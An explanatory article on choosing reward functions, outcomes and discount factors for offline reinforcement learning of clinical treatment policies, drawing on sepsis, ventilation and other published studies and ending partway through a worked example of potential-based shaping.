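# Setting reward functions and discount factors for clinical reinforcement learning without trial and error

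## Treatment as a decision process, and why its settings cannot be tuned by trial

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a rule for making a series of decisions, and a numerical reward measures its success. The program ordinarily learns by trial and error, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Yu, Liu and Nemati, 2019) describes. It acts, receives a reward, moves to a new situation and gradually favours the actions that lead to more reward. Much of medicine also involves a series of linked decisions. An intensive care doctor changes doses several times a day, the effect of each dose depends on the doses before it, and the outcome that matters may come weeks later.

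Researchers have therefore tried to derive treatment rules for sepsis, mechanical ventilation, dialysis and other problems from a fixed set of past hospital records, without trying anything on patients. This is called offline reinforcement learning. The records contain measurements, doses and outcomes but no definition of good treatment, so someone has to write one in numbers before learning starts. That definition consists of a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of a patient's course, and a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones.

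### One patient in four-hour steps

The best-known system of this kind is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) presented in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Sepsis is a severe infection with life-threatening organ dysfunction. The team used 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, an open database of intensive care records from a Boston teaching hospital, to study how much intravenous fluid and vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels) a patient should receive in each four-hour period.

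In an invented example, a woman with pneumonia arrives in intensive care at eight in the morning with low blood pressure and failing kidneys. Her *state* consists of her measurements at that moment, her age, her earlier illnesses and her treatment so far. Komorowski and colleagues extracted 48 such variables for every four-hour *time step* and used a clustering algorithm to sort these snapshots into 750 groups of similar ones. In their model, her state is the number of her group. Two further states, death and discharge, end the course of treatment.

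Her doctors now choose an *action*. The model allows five levels of fluid (none, or one of four ranges taken from the doses that clinicians gave) and five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 combinations. At noon her new measurements move her to a different group, which is called a *transition*. The team estimated the chance of each transition by counting how often, in the training records, patients in one group who received a given dose were in each other group four hours later. This method assumes that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the patient reached that state. A model with that property, made of states, actions, transition chances and rewards, is a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

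The *reward* in the AI Clinician is zero at every step but the last. There the patient's course earns +100 if she was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if she was not. A single payment of this sort is a terminal reward; many other systems add intermediate rewards along the way, for instance for a blood pressure within range. The *return* is the sum of all rewards over the course, each one multiplied by the *discount factor* γ (a number from 0 to 1) once for every step that it lies in the future:

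G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T

The AI Clinician uses γ = 0.99, which gives late deaths nearly as much weight as early ones. Its records cover up to 72 hours, or 18 steps. If the woman survives and her record has all 18 steps, her return is 0.99¹⁷ × 100, or about 84, from the first decision and 100 from the last.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the treatment to use in each state, either as one fixed dose or as a probability for each dose. The treatment pattern of the clinicians in the records is a policy too, the *behaviour policy*. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the expected return after taking that action there and following the policy from then on. Suppose that 80 of 100 patients in the woman's state survive after one dose and 70 of 100 after another. Before discounting, the Q-values are 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60 and 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 100 = 40, and a policy that maximises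 return picks the higher. For the best possible policy the Q-values satisfy an equation that links each step to the next:

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

Here T is the chance of moving to state s′, R is the reward on arriving there, the sum runs over all next states, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The team solved the model by policy iteration, which starts from a random policy, computes its values, switches every state to the action with the highest value, and repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing. The resulting policy would have given less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors did. In the second database, used for testing, patients received vasopressors 17% of the time and would have received them 30% of the time under the learned policy.

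After the team chose rewards of ±100 and a discount factor of 0.99, the rest of the calculation was mechanical. If they had chosen other values, policy iteration would have returned the best policy for those values.

### Tuning where mistakes are cheap

In games and robotics, designers seldom get the reward right the first time, but they don't have to, because they can train a policy, watch what it does, change the reward and train again. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a two-legged robot meant to walk. If it is rewarded only for moving forward, it may learn to crawl, which is more stable. Anyone watching can see the fault, and adding a reward for staying upright may fix it.

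Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* and found that 92% had used trial and error for their latest reward function. To study the effects of this practice, they used a small grid game in which a simulated creature must spend as many of 200 steps as possible without hunger. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the creature can eat only when it is not thirsty. The true score is the number of steps without hunger, but a designer can also reward the creature for other things, such as not being thirsty, to speed up learning.

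Booth and colleagues trained agents with 5,196 different reward functions and ranked the functions by the agents' true scores. The ranking at γ = 0.99 was almost unrelated to the ranking at γ = 0.8 (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 no relation). One reward function led to a total score over training of roughly 5,000 to 20,000 at γ = 0.99 and 87,000 to 102,000 at γ = 0.8. Changing the learning rate or the algorithm reshuffled the rankings in much the same way. A reward tuned by watching results is therefore tuned to one learning set-up, and it can fail when any part of that set-up changes. The team calls this overfitting, by analogy with a statistical model that fits its training data too closely.

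They then asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them graduate students, to design a reward for the game. Of the 22 whose results allowed the test, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward function that worked markedly better under some standard algorithm than the one they submitted. Of all participants, 53% submitted a reward that did not encode the task in every layout of the game, so even a perfect learner would have done the wrong thing in some layouts. The usual cause was that participants scored each situation by how good it was, as most of them did, without adding up what a creature could collect over time. One gave 1.0 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being hungry only, −0.35 for being thirsty only and −1.0 for both. Each number looks sensible alone, but the best policy under them is to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 at every step.

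Booth and colleagues acknowledge that this is one toy game. It is also a lenient test, because the participants had a true score, could retrain as often as they liked, and saw the result within the hour.

### What medicine takes away

A clinical designer cannot tune a reward function by trial and error, because training a policy and watching it would mean letting it treat people, and any bad result that prompted a change to the reward would already have happened to someone. Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), who try to automate reward design in *medR*, write that clinical rewards "are not verifiable" because nobody can test candidates by deploying them, and that designers still choose the weights in these rewards largely ad hoc. Simulators help only partly, since for most diseases none reproduces patients well enough.

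Records cannot replace the missing trials, because they contain only what clinicians did. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) encountered this problem in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, which deals with the same sepsis problem. Their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores (a 0 to 24 scale of organ failure, higher being worse). Doctors treat most such patients aggressively and many still die, so the data associate aggressive treatment with death and contain very few examples of minimal treatment. A program learning from records cannot correct its estimate by trying minimal treatment and seeing it fail, as a game-playing program could with a bad move.

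The gap between the learned policy and doctors' choices can be wide even for moderately ill patients. In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) rebuilt the AI Clinician and examined one state with mostly normal measurements, which occurs 632 times in the training data. Doctors most often chose 30 ml of fluid and no vasopressor. The learned policy recommended 848 ml and a substantial vasopressor dose, a combination that doctors had chosen 6 times.

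### Off-policy evaluation

The remaining option is off-policy evaluation, which estimates from old records how a new policy would have performed. Its most direct form, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would have.

1. Estimate the behaviour policy, that is, how often clinicians gave each dose in each state.
2. For each step of a patient's record, divide the probability of the actual dose under the new policy by its probability under the behaviour policy. If the new policy would give that dose 80% of the time and clinicians gave it 40% of the time, the ratio is 2.
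3. Multiply the ratios over the whole course to get the patient's weight. Ratios of 1.6, 2 and 1 make a weight of 3.2.
4. Take the weighted average of the returns. With one survivor of weight 3.2 and one death of weight 0.4, and ignoring discounting, the estimate is (3.2 × 100 − 0.4 × 100) / 3.6, or about 78. The plain average of the two is 0.

If the new policy always gives one fixed dose per state, a single departure by the doctors sets a patient's weight to zero. Komorowski and colleagues therefore softened their policy to take the recommended action 99% of the time and spread the remaining 1% over the others. The further a policy departs from clinical practice, the fewer patients effectively count, and *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) concludes that a policy has to stay close to existing practice to be evaluated reliably. Other methods run the policy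 in a statistical model of how patients respond, or fit Q-values for the new policy directly, and some combine these with weighting.

All of these estimates inherit the biases of the records. Critics of the AI Clinician pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs often scored higher than the doctors. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that weighting for such a policy discards every patient who received a drug, which leaves only the healthiest to evaluate. They denied that the same bias explained their own result, since their policy gives more vasopressor than doctors do. Their explanation of the no-drug policy's high score is convincing, but it also means that a high estimate is weak evidence until someone has checked which patients produced it.

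### Why returns cannot rank rewards

Even perfect off-policy evaluation would not settle which reward function to use. It estimates V_r(π), the expected return of policy π under reward function r, so it can be used to compare any two policies when r is fixed. But a designer choosing between two reward functions wants to compare two policies, each scored by the reward function it was trained on. Those scores are in different units, so comparing them is meaningless.

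The value of a policy changes with the discount factor and the reward scale even when the patients, treatments and deaths stay the same. In a footnote, Gottesman and colleagues approximate this value as γᵀ × 100 × (1 − 2m) for rewards of ±100, a mortality m and an average course of T steps. Their patients had a mortality of 21% and an average course of 13 steps, so the doctors' policy is worth about 30 at γ = 0.95 and about 51 at γ = 0.99. With rewards of ±1, it is worth about 0.3 at γ = 0.95.

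Converting a policy's estimated value back into a death rate is also a good way to check it, because mortality has a meaning independent of the reward. Komorowski and colleagues tested their policy on 79,073 admissions from other American hospitals, where 16.4% of patients had died in hospital, and reported median values of 56.9 for the doctors and 84.5 for the AI policy. On a scale of ±100, a value of 84.5 implies that fewer than 8% of patients would die, and accounting for discounting lowers the implied figure further. Halving deaths from sepsis by adjusting two treatments would be extraordinary, so the estimate is more likely to be too high.

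Scoring every policy on one common measure is worth doing. *DeepEN* (2025), a system for tube feeding in intensive care, does something like this by converting estimated returns into mortality, using the relation between the two among patients whom clinicians treated. Xu and colleagues grade candidate rewards partly by how well they track a score that combines survival and a stable SOFA. But somebody still has to choose the measure and so decide what counts as a good result. Booth and colleagues could tell which rewards were wrong only because the game came with a true score. Often, policies are evaluated with the same reward they were trained on. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) does this in its model-based evaluation, which would therefore miss a fault in the reward function.

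Statistical significance is not a reliable guide to choosing a reward either. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, trained and evaluated policies for preventing blood clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients under several rewards built on a disability score at three months. With a standard reward, the estimated gain over physicians was +0.0069 (p = 0.048). Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised it to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002). When Rhee subtracted from both parts of the reward what a patient's condition at admission predicted, the gain fell to +0.0025 (p = 0.29). A designer choosing by these results would take the second reward. Rhee rejects it because severe strokes lead to both different treatment and worse disability, so the reward largely measures how ill patients were to begin with. The study is a single-author preprint from one registry, and Rhee presents the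 subtraction as a stress test, not a cure. Still, the objection to the second reward rests on knowledge of strokes and prescribing, and that reward had the lowest p-value of the three.

A reward function therefore needs a justification from outside the data used to train and test the policy. When asked by critics why they had not rewarded a safe blood pressure, Komorowski and colleagues cited physiological evidence from randomised trials in which better short-term readings of blood pressure, urine output or oxygenation had gone with worse survival. They also said of survival at 90 days that "this is what matters to patients", a value judgement that no quantity of intensive care records could have supplied.

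## Choosing the outcome that the reward stands for

The designer of a reward function has to choose which result of treatment it stands for. Most of the systems described so far use death, either in hospital or within 90 days. Alternatives from intensive care trials combine survival with time off machines. Decision models for chronic disease can use quality-adjusted life years, which weight each year of life by the patient's health. These outcomes differ in when they are known, how much information one patient's record provides, how much treatment can change them, and what they assume about which results are better.

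| Outcome | When known | Information per patient | How far treatment moves it | Value judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | At discharge | One of two values, with few deaths in many groups | Usually little | Leaving alive is a success, whatever follows |
| Death within 90 days | Day 90, with follow-up after discharge | One of two values | Usually little, and later care also affects it | All survivors at day 90 count the same |
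| Ventilator-free days | Day 28 | One number from 0 to 28 | Directly, for ventilator settings and weaning | A death equals four weeks on the ventilator |
| Days free of organ support | Often day 21, with deaths up to discharge | One number, often from −1 to 22 | Directly, for treatments of shock or lung failure | A day on vasopressors is as bad as a day on a ventilator |
| Quality-adjusted life years | Over years, usually through a model | A reward in every period | Strongly, where treatment changes symptoms or side effects | A shorter life in better health can be worth more than a longer one |

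### Death as the only outcome

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, set the reward at +100 for discharge alive, −100 for death in hospital and zero before that. They used 36,570 hospital stays of patients who needed oxygen on arrival to train and test a policy that decides each day whether to give a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete more water. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Ventilator Settings for Patients on Invasive Mechanical Ventilation*, also based their terminal reward on hospital death, arguing that intensive care exists to save lives, which makes mortality "a definitive measure of success".

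There is a good case for basing the reward on survival. Nearly all patients and families care about it, two hospitals will agree on whether a patient died, and no policy can improve 90-day survival by changing how staff record the treatment. Hospital death is easier to game, because sending dying patients home sooner lowers it. Using survival alone also means the designer doesn't have to weigh one outcome against another. If the reward is a for survival and b for death, with a larger than b and no discounting, the expected return is b + (a − b) × the chance of survival, so policies rank in the same order whichever two values the designer picks.

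Mortality is a difficult outcome to learn from, mainly because most treatments change the risk of death only slightly. In *Sample size estimation in clinical trials using ventilator-free days*, Renard Triché, Futier and colleagues (2023) call mortality a robust endpoint but note that most published randomised trials that aimed to reduce it had negative results. A program learning from records has the same problem without the benefit of randomisation. In the diuretic study, only 5.2% of the 29,765 hospital stays used for training ended in death, and those 1,555 deaths had to inform the values of all 60 states in the model. Lee and colleagues sensibly left the decision to clinicians in 36 of the 60 states, where the estimated difference between the choices was too small for the reward to give useful guidance. Their policy clearly departed from usual practice in only 2 states. For patients who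 passed through those 2 states, the estimated mortality fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

Death also depends on much besides the treatment. In *IntelliLung*, a project on ventilator settings, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) reject mortality as the sole reward because it depends on the underlying disease and the patient's other illnesses. A long gap between the modelled treatment and the outcome makes this problem worse. Liu and colleagues modelled at most the first 48 hours of ventilation, so everything between then and discharge added noise to their reward. The AI Clinician covers up to 72 hours and is scored on survival almost three months later.

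A treatment can also help without changing mortality. *Corticosteroids in septic shock* (2026) reviews trials of steroids and finds that their most reproducible benefit is ending shock and the need for vasopressors sooner, while their effect on mortality has varied. A reward based only on death does not count that benefit. It also scores a survivor who walks home the same as one who leaves the hospital unable to dress without help.

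Finally, some patients die because they or their families have chosen comfort over longer life. *End-of-life decisions in Greek intensive care units* (2010) followed 306 patients who died in eight units, and 41% had full support to the end. For the others, staff withheld resuscitation (48%), withheld other treatment (8%) or withdrew treatment (3%). In the French unit described in *Eligibility of patients withheld or withdrawn from life-sustaining treatment to organ donation* (2013), 76 of 143 deaths from circulatory arrest followed a formal decision to withhold or withdraw treatment. A reward of −100 for each death counts all of these as failures. A program trained on it may learn to associate lighter treatment with death and recommend aggressive care for a patient who had asked staff to stop.

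### Ventilator-free days

Researchers proposed ventilator-free days in 1994 for trials in acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. The count usually covers 28 days. A patient scores 28 − x if they come off the ventilator on day x, stay off it and are alive on day 28. They score 0 if they die by day 28 or still need the ventilator then. Yousuf and colleagues use a variant in which a patient who comes off the ventilator and later dies scores the days between the two events.

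| Patient's course | Usual definition | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Off the ventilator at day 5, survives | 23 | 23 |
| Off at day 20, survives | 8 | 8 |
| Still on the ventilator at day 28, survives | 0 | 0 |
| Off at day 5, dies at day 15 | 0 | 10 |
| Dies on the ventilator | 0 | 0 |

Yousuf and colleagues chose the variant because it separates patients who die after leaving the ventilator from those who die on it. But it also gives a patient who dies on day 15 a higher score than one who recovers after 20 days of ventilation, so training on it would reward a policy more for the death than for the recovery. The usual definition avoids this. *Adjunct Low-Dose Dexmedetomidine for Sedation in Mechanically Ventilated Children* (2026), a trial report, justifies that definition on the grounds that patients who die early should not earn apparently favourable free days.

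Ventilator-free days are attractive because they register changes that mortality misses. *Alternative approaches to analyzing ventilator-free days, mortality and duration of ventilation* (Serpa, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) simulated trials with 300 patients in each group. When a treatment cut ventilation from 8 days to 5 and left mortality at 15%, a comparison of deaths detected a difference in 4% of the simulated trials, and a standard rank test on ventilator-free days detected one in 96% of them. When the treatment cut mortality from 25% to 15% and left ventilation unchanged, the comparison of deaths detected a difference in 84% of the trials and the rank test in 56%. Ventilator-free days therefore suit treatments that mainly shorten ventilation.

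Ventilator-free days score death the same as 28 days of ventilation, though few patients would consider them equally bad. *Re-analysis of ventilator-free days (VFD) in acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS) studies* (2023) reports that 187 patients scored 0 in HARP-2, a trial of simvastatin in lung failure. Of these, 132 had died and 55 were alive but not yet breathing unaided. A policy trained on this score gets no reward for keeping patients like those 55 alive.

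The more serious problem appears when the scores are averaged, as they are in an expected return. If a share m of patients die and the survivors all come off the ventilator before day 28, after d days on average, the mean score is

(1 − m) × (28 − d)

One possible reward is the number of ventilator-free days in a 28-day window, with death scored as zero. If mortality is 20% and survivors spend 8 days on the ventilator, the mean reward is 0.8 × (28 − 8) = 16. If ventilation falls to 7 days, the mean stays at 16 even when mortality rises to 23.8%. One day less on the ventilator for each survivor therefore offsets nearly 4 more deaths per 100 patients. With a 60-day window it offsets about 1.5, so the length of the window determines how much deaths count in the reward relative to days on the ventilator.

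*Ventilator-Free Day Outcomes Can Be Misleading* gives a starker example. A median of 10 ventilator-free days can mean that 10% of patients died and survivors spent a median of 14 days on the ventilator, or that 40% died and survivors spent a median of 5. If those durations were averages, the mean scores would be 12.6 and 13.8, so maximising the mean score would favour the group with four times the deaths. Schoenfeld and Bernard (2002) warned in *Statistical evaluation of ventilator-free days as an efficacy measure in clinical trials* that using the measure while ignoring mortality could mislead. Trial researchers can guard against this by also reporting deaths and ventilation separately, but a reinforcement learning program receives only the combined number.

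Serpa and colleagues describe methods that compare two patients on survival first, and on ventilation only if they tie on survival. A reward function can come close to this with a large penalty for death. If each death scores −D instead of 0, the mean becomes (1 − m) × (28 − d) − m × D. For the patients above, a D of 140 lowers the exchange rate to about half a death per 100 for each day saved. The designer has then stated the rate, but whether it is right is for patients and doctors to decide.

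The designer also has to decide how to count ventilator-free days when a patient goes back on the ventilator. An earlier review cited in the HARP-2 re-analysis found 13 different definitions of ventilator-free days among the 34 reports that defined them. Of the 26 trials that Renard Triché and colleagues examined, 9 restarted the count when a patient went back on the ventilator, 7 added up the separate free periods and 10 had no stated rule. If the score ignores returns to the ventilator, taking patients off too early can easily raise it. In ADRENAL, one of the steroid trials, hydrocortisone shortened the first episode of ventilation from a median of 7 days to 6, but did not significantly increase the days alive and off the ventilator when repeat episodes were counted.

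Ventilator-free days are least useful as a measure in groups of very ill patients. *Use of oXiris® vs standard AN69ST filters in sepsis-associated acute kidney injury* (2026) compared two blood filters in 81 patients, about 69% of whom died within 28 days. Only 18 patients had any ventilator-free days, so the score was hardly more informative than a count of survivors.

### Days free of organ support, and days out of hospital

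Sepsis damages more than the lungs, so many trials also count days without other kinds of support. *Effect of P2Y12 Inhibitors on Organ Support–Free Survival in Critically Ill Patients*, a COVID-19 trial, counted days without intensive care support for breathing or circulation up to day 21. It scored any in-hospital death up to day 90 as −1. *Therapeutic-dose heparin combined with antiplatelets in noncritically ill patients with COVID-19* used the same kind of scale and gave a score of 22 to survivors who never needed support.

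Scoring death as −1 makes it the worst result, which is enough for an analysis that uses only the order of the scores. But reinforcement learning adds and averages the scores, so the −1 makes death only one day worse than surviving with no free days. In *Use of days alive without life support and similar count outcomes*, Granholm, Kaas-Hansen and colleagues (2023) reanalysed a trial of two steroid doses in COVID-19. When they averaged the predictions of one of their models with death scored as −1 instead of 0, the estimated difference between the doses rose only from 1.28 days to 1.32.

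A second problem arises when the treatment is itself a form of support that the outcome counts. *Update to the Vitamin C, Thiamine and Steroids in Sepsis (VICTAS) protocol* defines a score for a sepsis trial as the number of days from the last use of a ventilator or vasopressor to day 30. This score works for vitamin C, but if a policy doses vasopressors, the score would partly reward the policy for its own actions, because withholding the drug raises the score of every patient who survives without it.

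Days out of hospital avoid this circularity and are closer to what patients want. *Individualized treatment rule for early steroid use in hospitalized patients* (2025) used them to decide which patients with pneumonia should receive steroids, scoring death as 0. But this outcome requires further choices, including which places count as out of hospital and how to score death. Shackleton, Vollam and colleagues (2025), in *Reporting of Hospital-Free Days As an Outcome Measure in Critical Care Trials*, reviewed 110 trials and found that 34 counted days in a nursing home, hospice or rehabilitation centre as free days, while 13 counted them as hospital days. More than half did not state how they scored death. The count also does not measure how patients feel or function after discharge. *Measuring quality-weighted hospital-free days in acute respiratory failure* (2024) describes an attempt to weight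 the days by patients' own reports.

### Quality-adjusted life years

For chronic disease, quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) apply that weighting over a whole lifetime. Each year of life counts in proportion to the patient's health, with 1 for full health and 0 for death, so two years at a weight of 0.7 make 1.4 QALYs. In a Markov decision process, the reward for each time step is the weight of the patient's current state multiplied by the length of the step, and the return without discounting is the patient's total QALYs.

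The best time for a transplant can depend on how the patient rates her present health. Suppose a woman with a failing liver can have a transplant now, with a 10% risk of dying in the operation and, if she survives, ten years of life at a quality weight of 0.8. Her expected total is 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 QALYs. If she waits a year, she has a 5% risk of dying at the end of it and then, being sicker, a 15% risk of dying in the operation. If she rates the year of waiting at 0.6, her expected total is 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.85 × 8, or about 7.06 QALYs, so having the operation now is better. If she rates that year at 0.8, the total is 7.26 and waiting is better.

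*Finding Optimal Cancer Treatment using Markov Decision Process* (Deb, Dalal and Basak, 2020) models stages of cancer as states and treatments as actions. The reward combines life expectancy with the patient's ability to return to her earlier life, so it resembles QALYs without using the standard weights. The method works backwards from the last period, choosing in each state the treatment with the highest sum of immediate reward and expected later reward. Deb and colleagues contrast a worker in her forties, for whom a demanding treatment may be worthwhile because she could return to work, with a retired patient whom the same treatment might leave bedridden.

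In their simulations, the best treatment often changed with the patient's financial status, which represents her ability to afford care. They welcome this as attention to her whole life, but one could equally object that the model recommends different care to a poor patient because she is poor. Any reward based on quality of life raises such questions and needs a source for its weights. Hospital databases seldom record how patients rate their health, let alone for years after discharge, which is a practical reason why QALYs are easier to use in simulated models than in offline learning from intensive care records.

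### Questions that settle the choice

For a given treatment, a designer can narrow the options by answering five questions before any training.

1. What are these patients being treated for? If some have chosen comfort, a reward for survival is wrong for them, and their records need separate handling from the time of that decision.
2. Have trials shown that the treatment can change the outcome? If it mainly shortens ventilation, deaths alone will teach a program very little.
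3. Does the outcome count the treatment itself? If so, the policy can raise its score by giving less of it.
4. Do the records contain the outcome for every patient, up to the same day? A 28-day score needs to include deaths after discharge.
5. How many extra deaths would the reward accept for one day less on a machine, or for a better state of health? The designer can calculate this and ask doctors and patients whether they agree.

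For fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, the third question rules out vasopressor-free days, which leaves 90-day survival as the safer choice even though it is noisy. For ventilator settings, ventilator-free days are a reasonable basis if repeat ventilation lowers the score and death carries a separate, large penalty. For a slow disease with burdensome treatment, QALYs fit best, preferably with weights from patients who have the disease.

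## Adding intermediate rewards and weighing them

If a designer rewards only survival, ventilator-free days or a similar outcome, the program receives one number for a whole series of decisions, and that number does not show which decisions helped. Many designers therefore add intermediate rewards for a measurement such as organ failure or blood oxygen, which give the program something to learn from at each step. These rewards also set how much the measurement counts relative to survival, and a large enough weight changes which treatment the program recommends.

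### Why one reward at the end teaches slowly

Most of the systems below use some form of Q-learning, which repeatedly moves the Q-value of each recorded action towards the reward at that step plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. When every reward before the last is zero, the first round of updates carries information about the last decision only. Each later round passes that information back one more decision, through estimates that are still rough. Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment*, used a reward of this kind, with 15 for survival, −15 for death and zero at every other step. They noted that training can be slow, and sped it up by more often replaying the steps that their network had predicted worst.

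Faster training does not make up for having too few patient outcomes. If 80% of the patients in some state survive on one dose and 82% on another, telling the two doses apart by the usual standards of a clinical trial takes about 6,000 patients on each. The AI Clinician has 750 states with 25 possible doses in each. The dataset in *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Ding and colleagues, 2019) has 15,415 patients, of whom 1,880 died, but more than 186,000 steps. Peng, Ding and colleagues used a step-by-step reward because it is hard to tell which action caused a death, and because they could not evaluate policies reliably with mortality as the objective.

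Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020) write in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?* that short-term rewards contain more signal. The link between a dose and the next measurement is easier to estimate than the link between a dose and survival. But improving that measurement may be the wrong goal. According to Riachi and colleagues, a reward for survival alone is simpler and harder to misspecify, but it needs more data and gives noisier off-policy estimates.

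### Rewards for a change in SOFA or lactate

Six months after their first sepsis paper, Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, kept the ±15 at the end and added a reward for every earlier step. It uses the SOFA score and lactate, an acid that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen:

r = −0.025u − 0.125 × (SOFA′ − SOFA) − 2 × tanh(lactate′ − lactate)

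The primes mark values one step later, and u is 1 if the SOFA score stays at the same nonzero value, and 0 otherwise. The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so a change in lactate can raise or lower the reward by at most 2. Raghu and colleagues capped this effect because the largest changes in lactate were far bigger than the average one, and they didn't want the intermediate rewards to outweigh the final reward.

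If a patient's SOFA falls from 8 to 7 and her lactate from 4 to 3 mmol/l, the reward is about 1.65, with 0.125 from SOFA and 1.52 from lactate. Her SOFA would have to fall by about 12 points, half the scale, to add as much reward as a 1 mmol/l fall in lactate. The function's first term subtracts 0.025 whether her SOFA stays at 1 or at 20, although Raghu and colleagues describe the function as penalising high SOFA scores.

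Because the cap applies to each step separately, the lactate rewards can still add up to nearly as much as the reward for survival. A patient whose lactate falls from 10 to 2 in eight equal steps earns about 12, compared with 15 for surviving. The total also depends on how quickly lactate changes. A patient whose lactate rises by 4 in one step loses 2.0, then earns 6.1 as it falls back in four steps of 1, and so finishes 4.1 ahead of a patient whose lactate never changed.

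Later work has reused this formula with little change. *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making* (2024) uses the same constants, although its outcome is death within 90 days and Raghu and colleagues used death during the stay. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) subtracts 0.1 per step for every point of SOFA, multiplies the change in SOFA by −1 and the lactate term by −2, and gives a final reward of ±25. Its constants came from trying several sets. *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies* (2023) treats changes in SOFA and in lactate, over one step and over two, as separate objectives instead of combining them into a single weighted sum.

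### Rewards for a lower predicted risk

Instead of choosing measurements and weights by hand, Peng and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the probability of death, f, from the patient's current measurements. They rewarded each step by how much the log-odds of death fell:

r = ln(f / (1 − f)) − ln(f′ / (1 − f′))

A patient whose predicted risk drops from 20% to 10% earns a reward of 0.81. Training the network in effect sets each measurement's weight by how strongly it is associated with death in the records. Peng and colleagues used no terminal reward.

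When these rewards are summed without discounting, each intermediate risk is added once and subtracted once, so only the risks at the beginning and end of the record remain. The policy is therefore trained to leave patients with a low *predicted* risk at the last recorded step, and a patient whose last measurements looked good counts as a success even if she then died. The network that predicts this risk classified 73.1% of test cases correctly.

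The logarithm also makes the reward favor treatments with more variable effects when risk is below 50%. Peng and colleagues chose it because predicted probabilities vary over a fairly small range, and it stretches differences at the ends of the scale. A fall in risk from 10% to 5% earns 0.75, while a fall from 55% to 50% earns 0.20, though each saves five lives in 100. If a treatment moves half of the patients at 30% risk to 10% and the other half to 50%, the average risk stays the same, but the mean reward is +0.25. The team's deep-learning policy chose the highest dose of both drugs 3.8 times as often as physicians. They suspected errors in the network that estimated the Q-values, but their experiment can't separate that explanation from an effect of the reward.

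### Rewards on the ventilator

For ventilator settings, *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kondrup, Jiralerspong et al., 2022) combines a terminal reward for 90-day survival with an intermediate reward for improvement in APACHE-II, a severity score that doctors calculate from vital signs, blood tests and medical history. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Liu et al., 2026) adds driving pressure, the pressure that stretches the lungs at each breath. Its intermediate reward is half the fall in APACHE-II plus half the fall in driving pressure, each as a fraction of its largest value in the data, and its terminal reward is ±1.

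Driving pressure is roughly the peak pressure minus the pressure left at the end of a breath. The program sets both, so it can earn this part of the reward just by lowering the peak pressure. That may well be good for the lungs, but the program earns the reward whether or not it is.

Yu and colleagues also ran the policies on 98 simulated patients. Their version of Kondrup and colleagues' method had a higher return than the clinicians' policy when estimated from records (0.79 against 0.46), but in the simulation it kept patients within limits for blood gases and airway pressure less often (35% of the time against 44%). Yu and colleagues' own method scored higher than both, with an estimated return of 0.87 and patients within limits 48% of the time.

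All these rewards are given for change. A safe-range term instead gives a reward at every step when a measurement is within set limits, for example 1 point for each hour with blood pressure between two values. A patient who is stable within the range therefore keeps receiving reward, whereas a reward for change would be zero. Range terms are easy to explain to doctors, who already work with such limits, but the rewards accumulate for as long as treatment lasts.

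### Potential-based shaping

There is one way to add intermediate rewards that provably leaves the best policy as it was. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, start from a potential Φ, which can be any score of how good a state is, and add the following at each step:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the present state and s′ the next. Over a course of T steps, the potential of every state along the way is added once and subtracted once, with the same discount, so the discounted sum is

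γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If Φ is zero in the states that end the course, only −Φ(s₀) remains in the sum. The starting state is fixed before the first decision, so no treatment can change the sum. In any state s, the Q-value of every action falls by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action does not change.

In an invented example, the potential is the negative of the SOFA score, death and discharge both have potential 0, and γ is 0.99. Two patients start with a SOFA score of 10.

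| Step | Patient who recovers | Added reward | Patient who dies | Added reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 → 8 | 2.08 | 10 → 12 | −1.88 |
| 2 | 8 → 6 | 2.06 | 12 → 15 | −2.85 |
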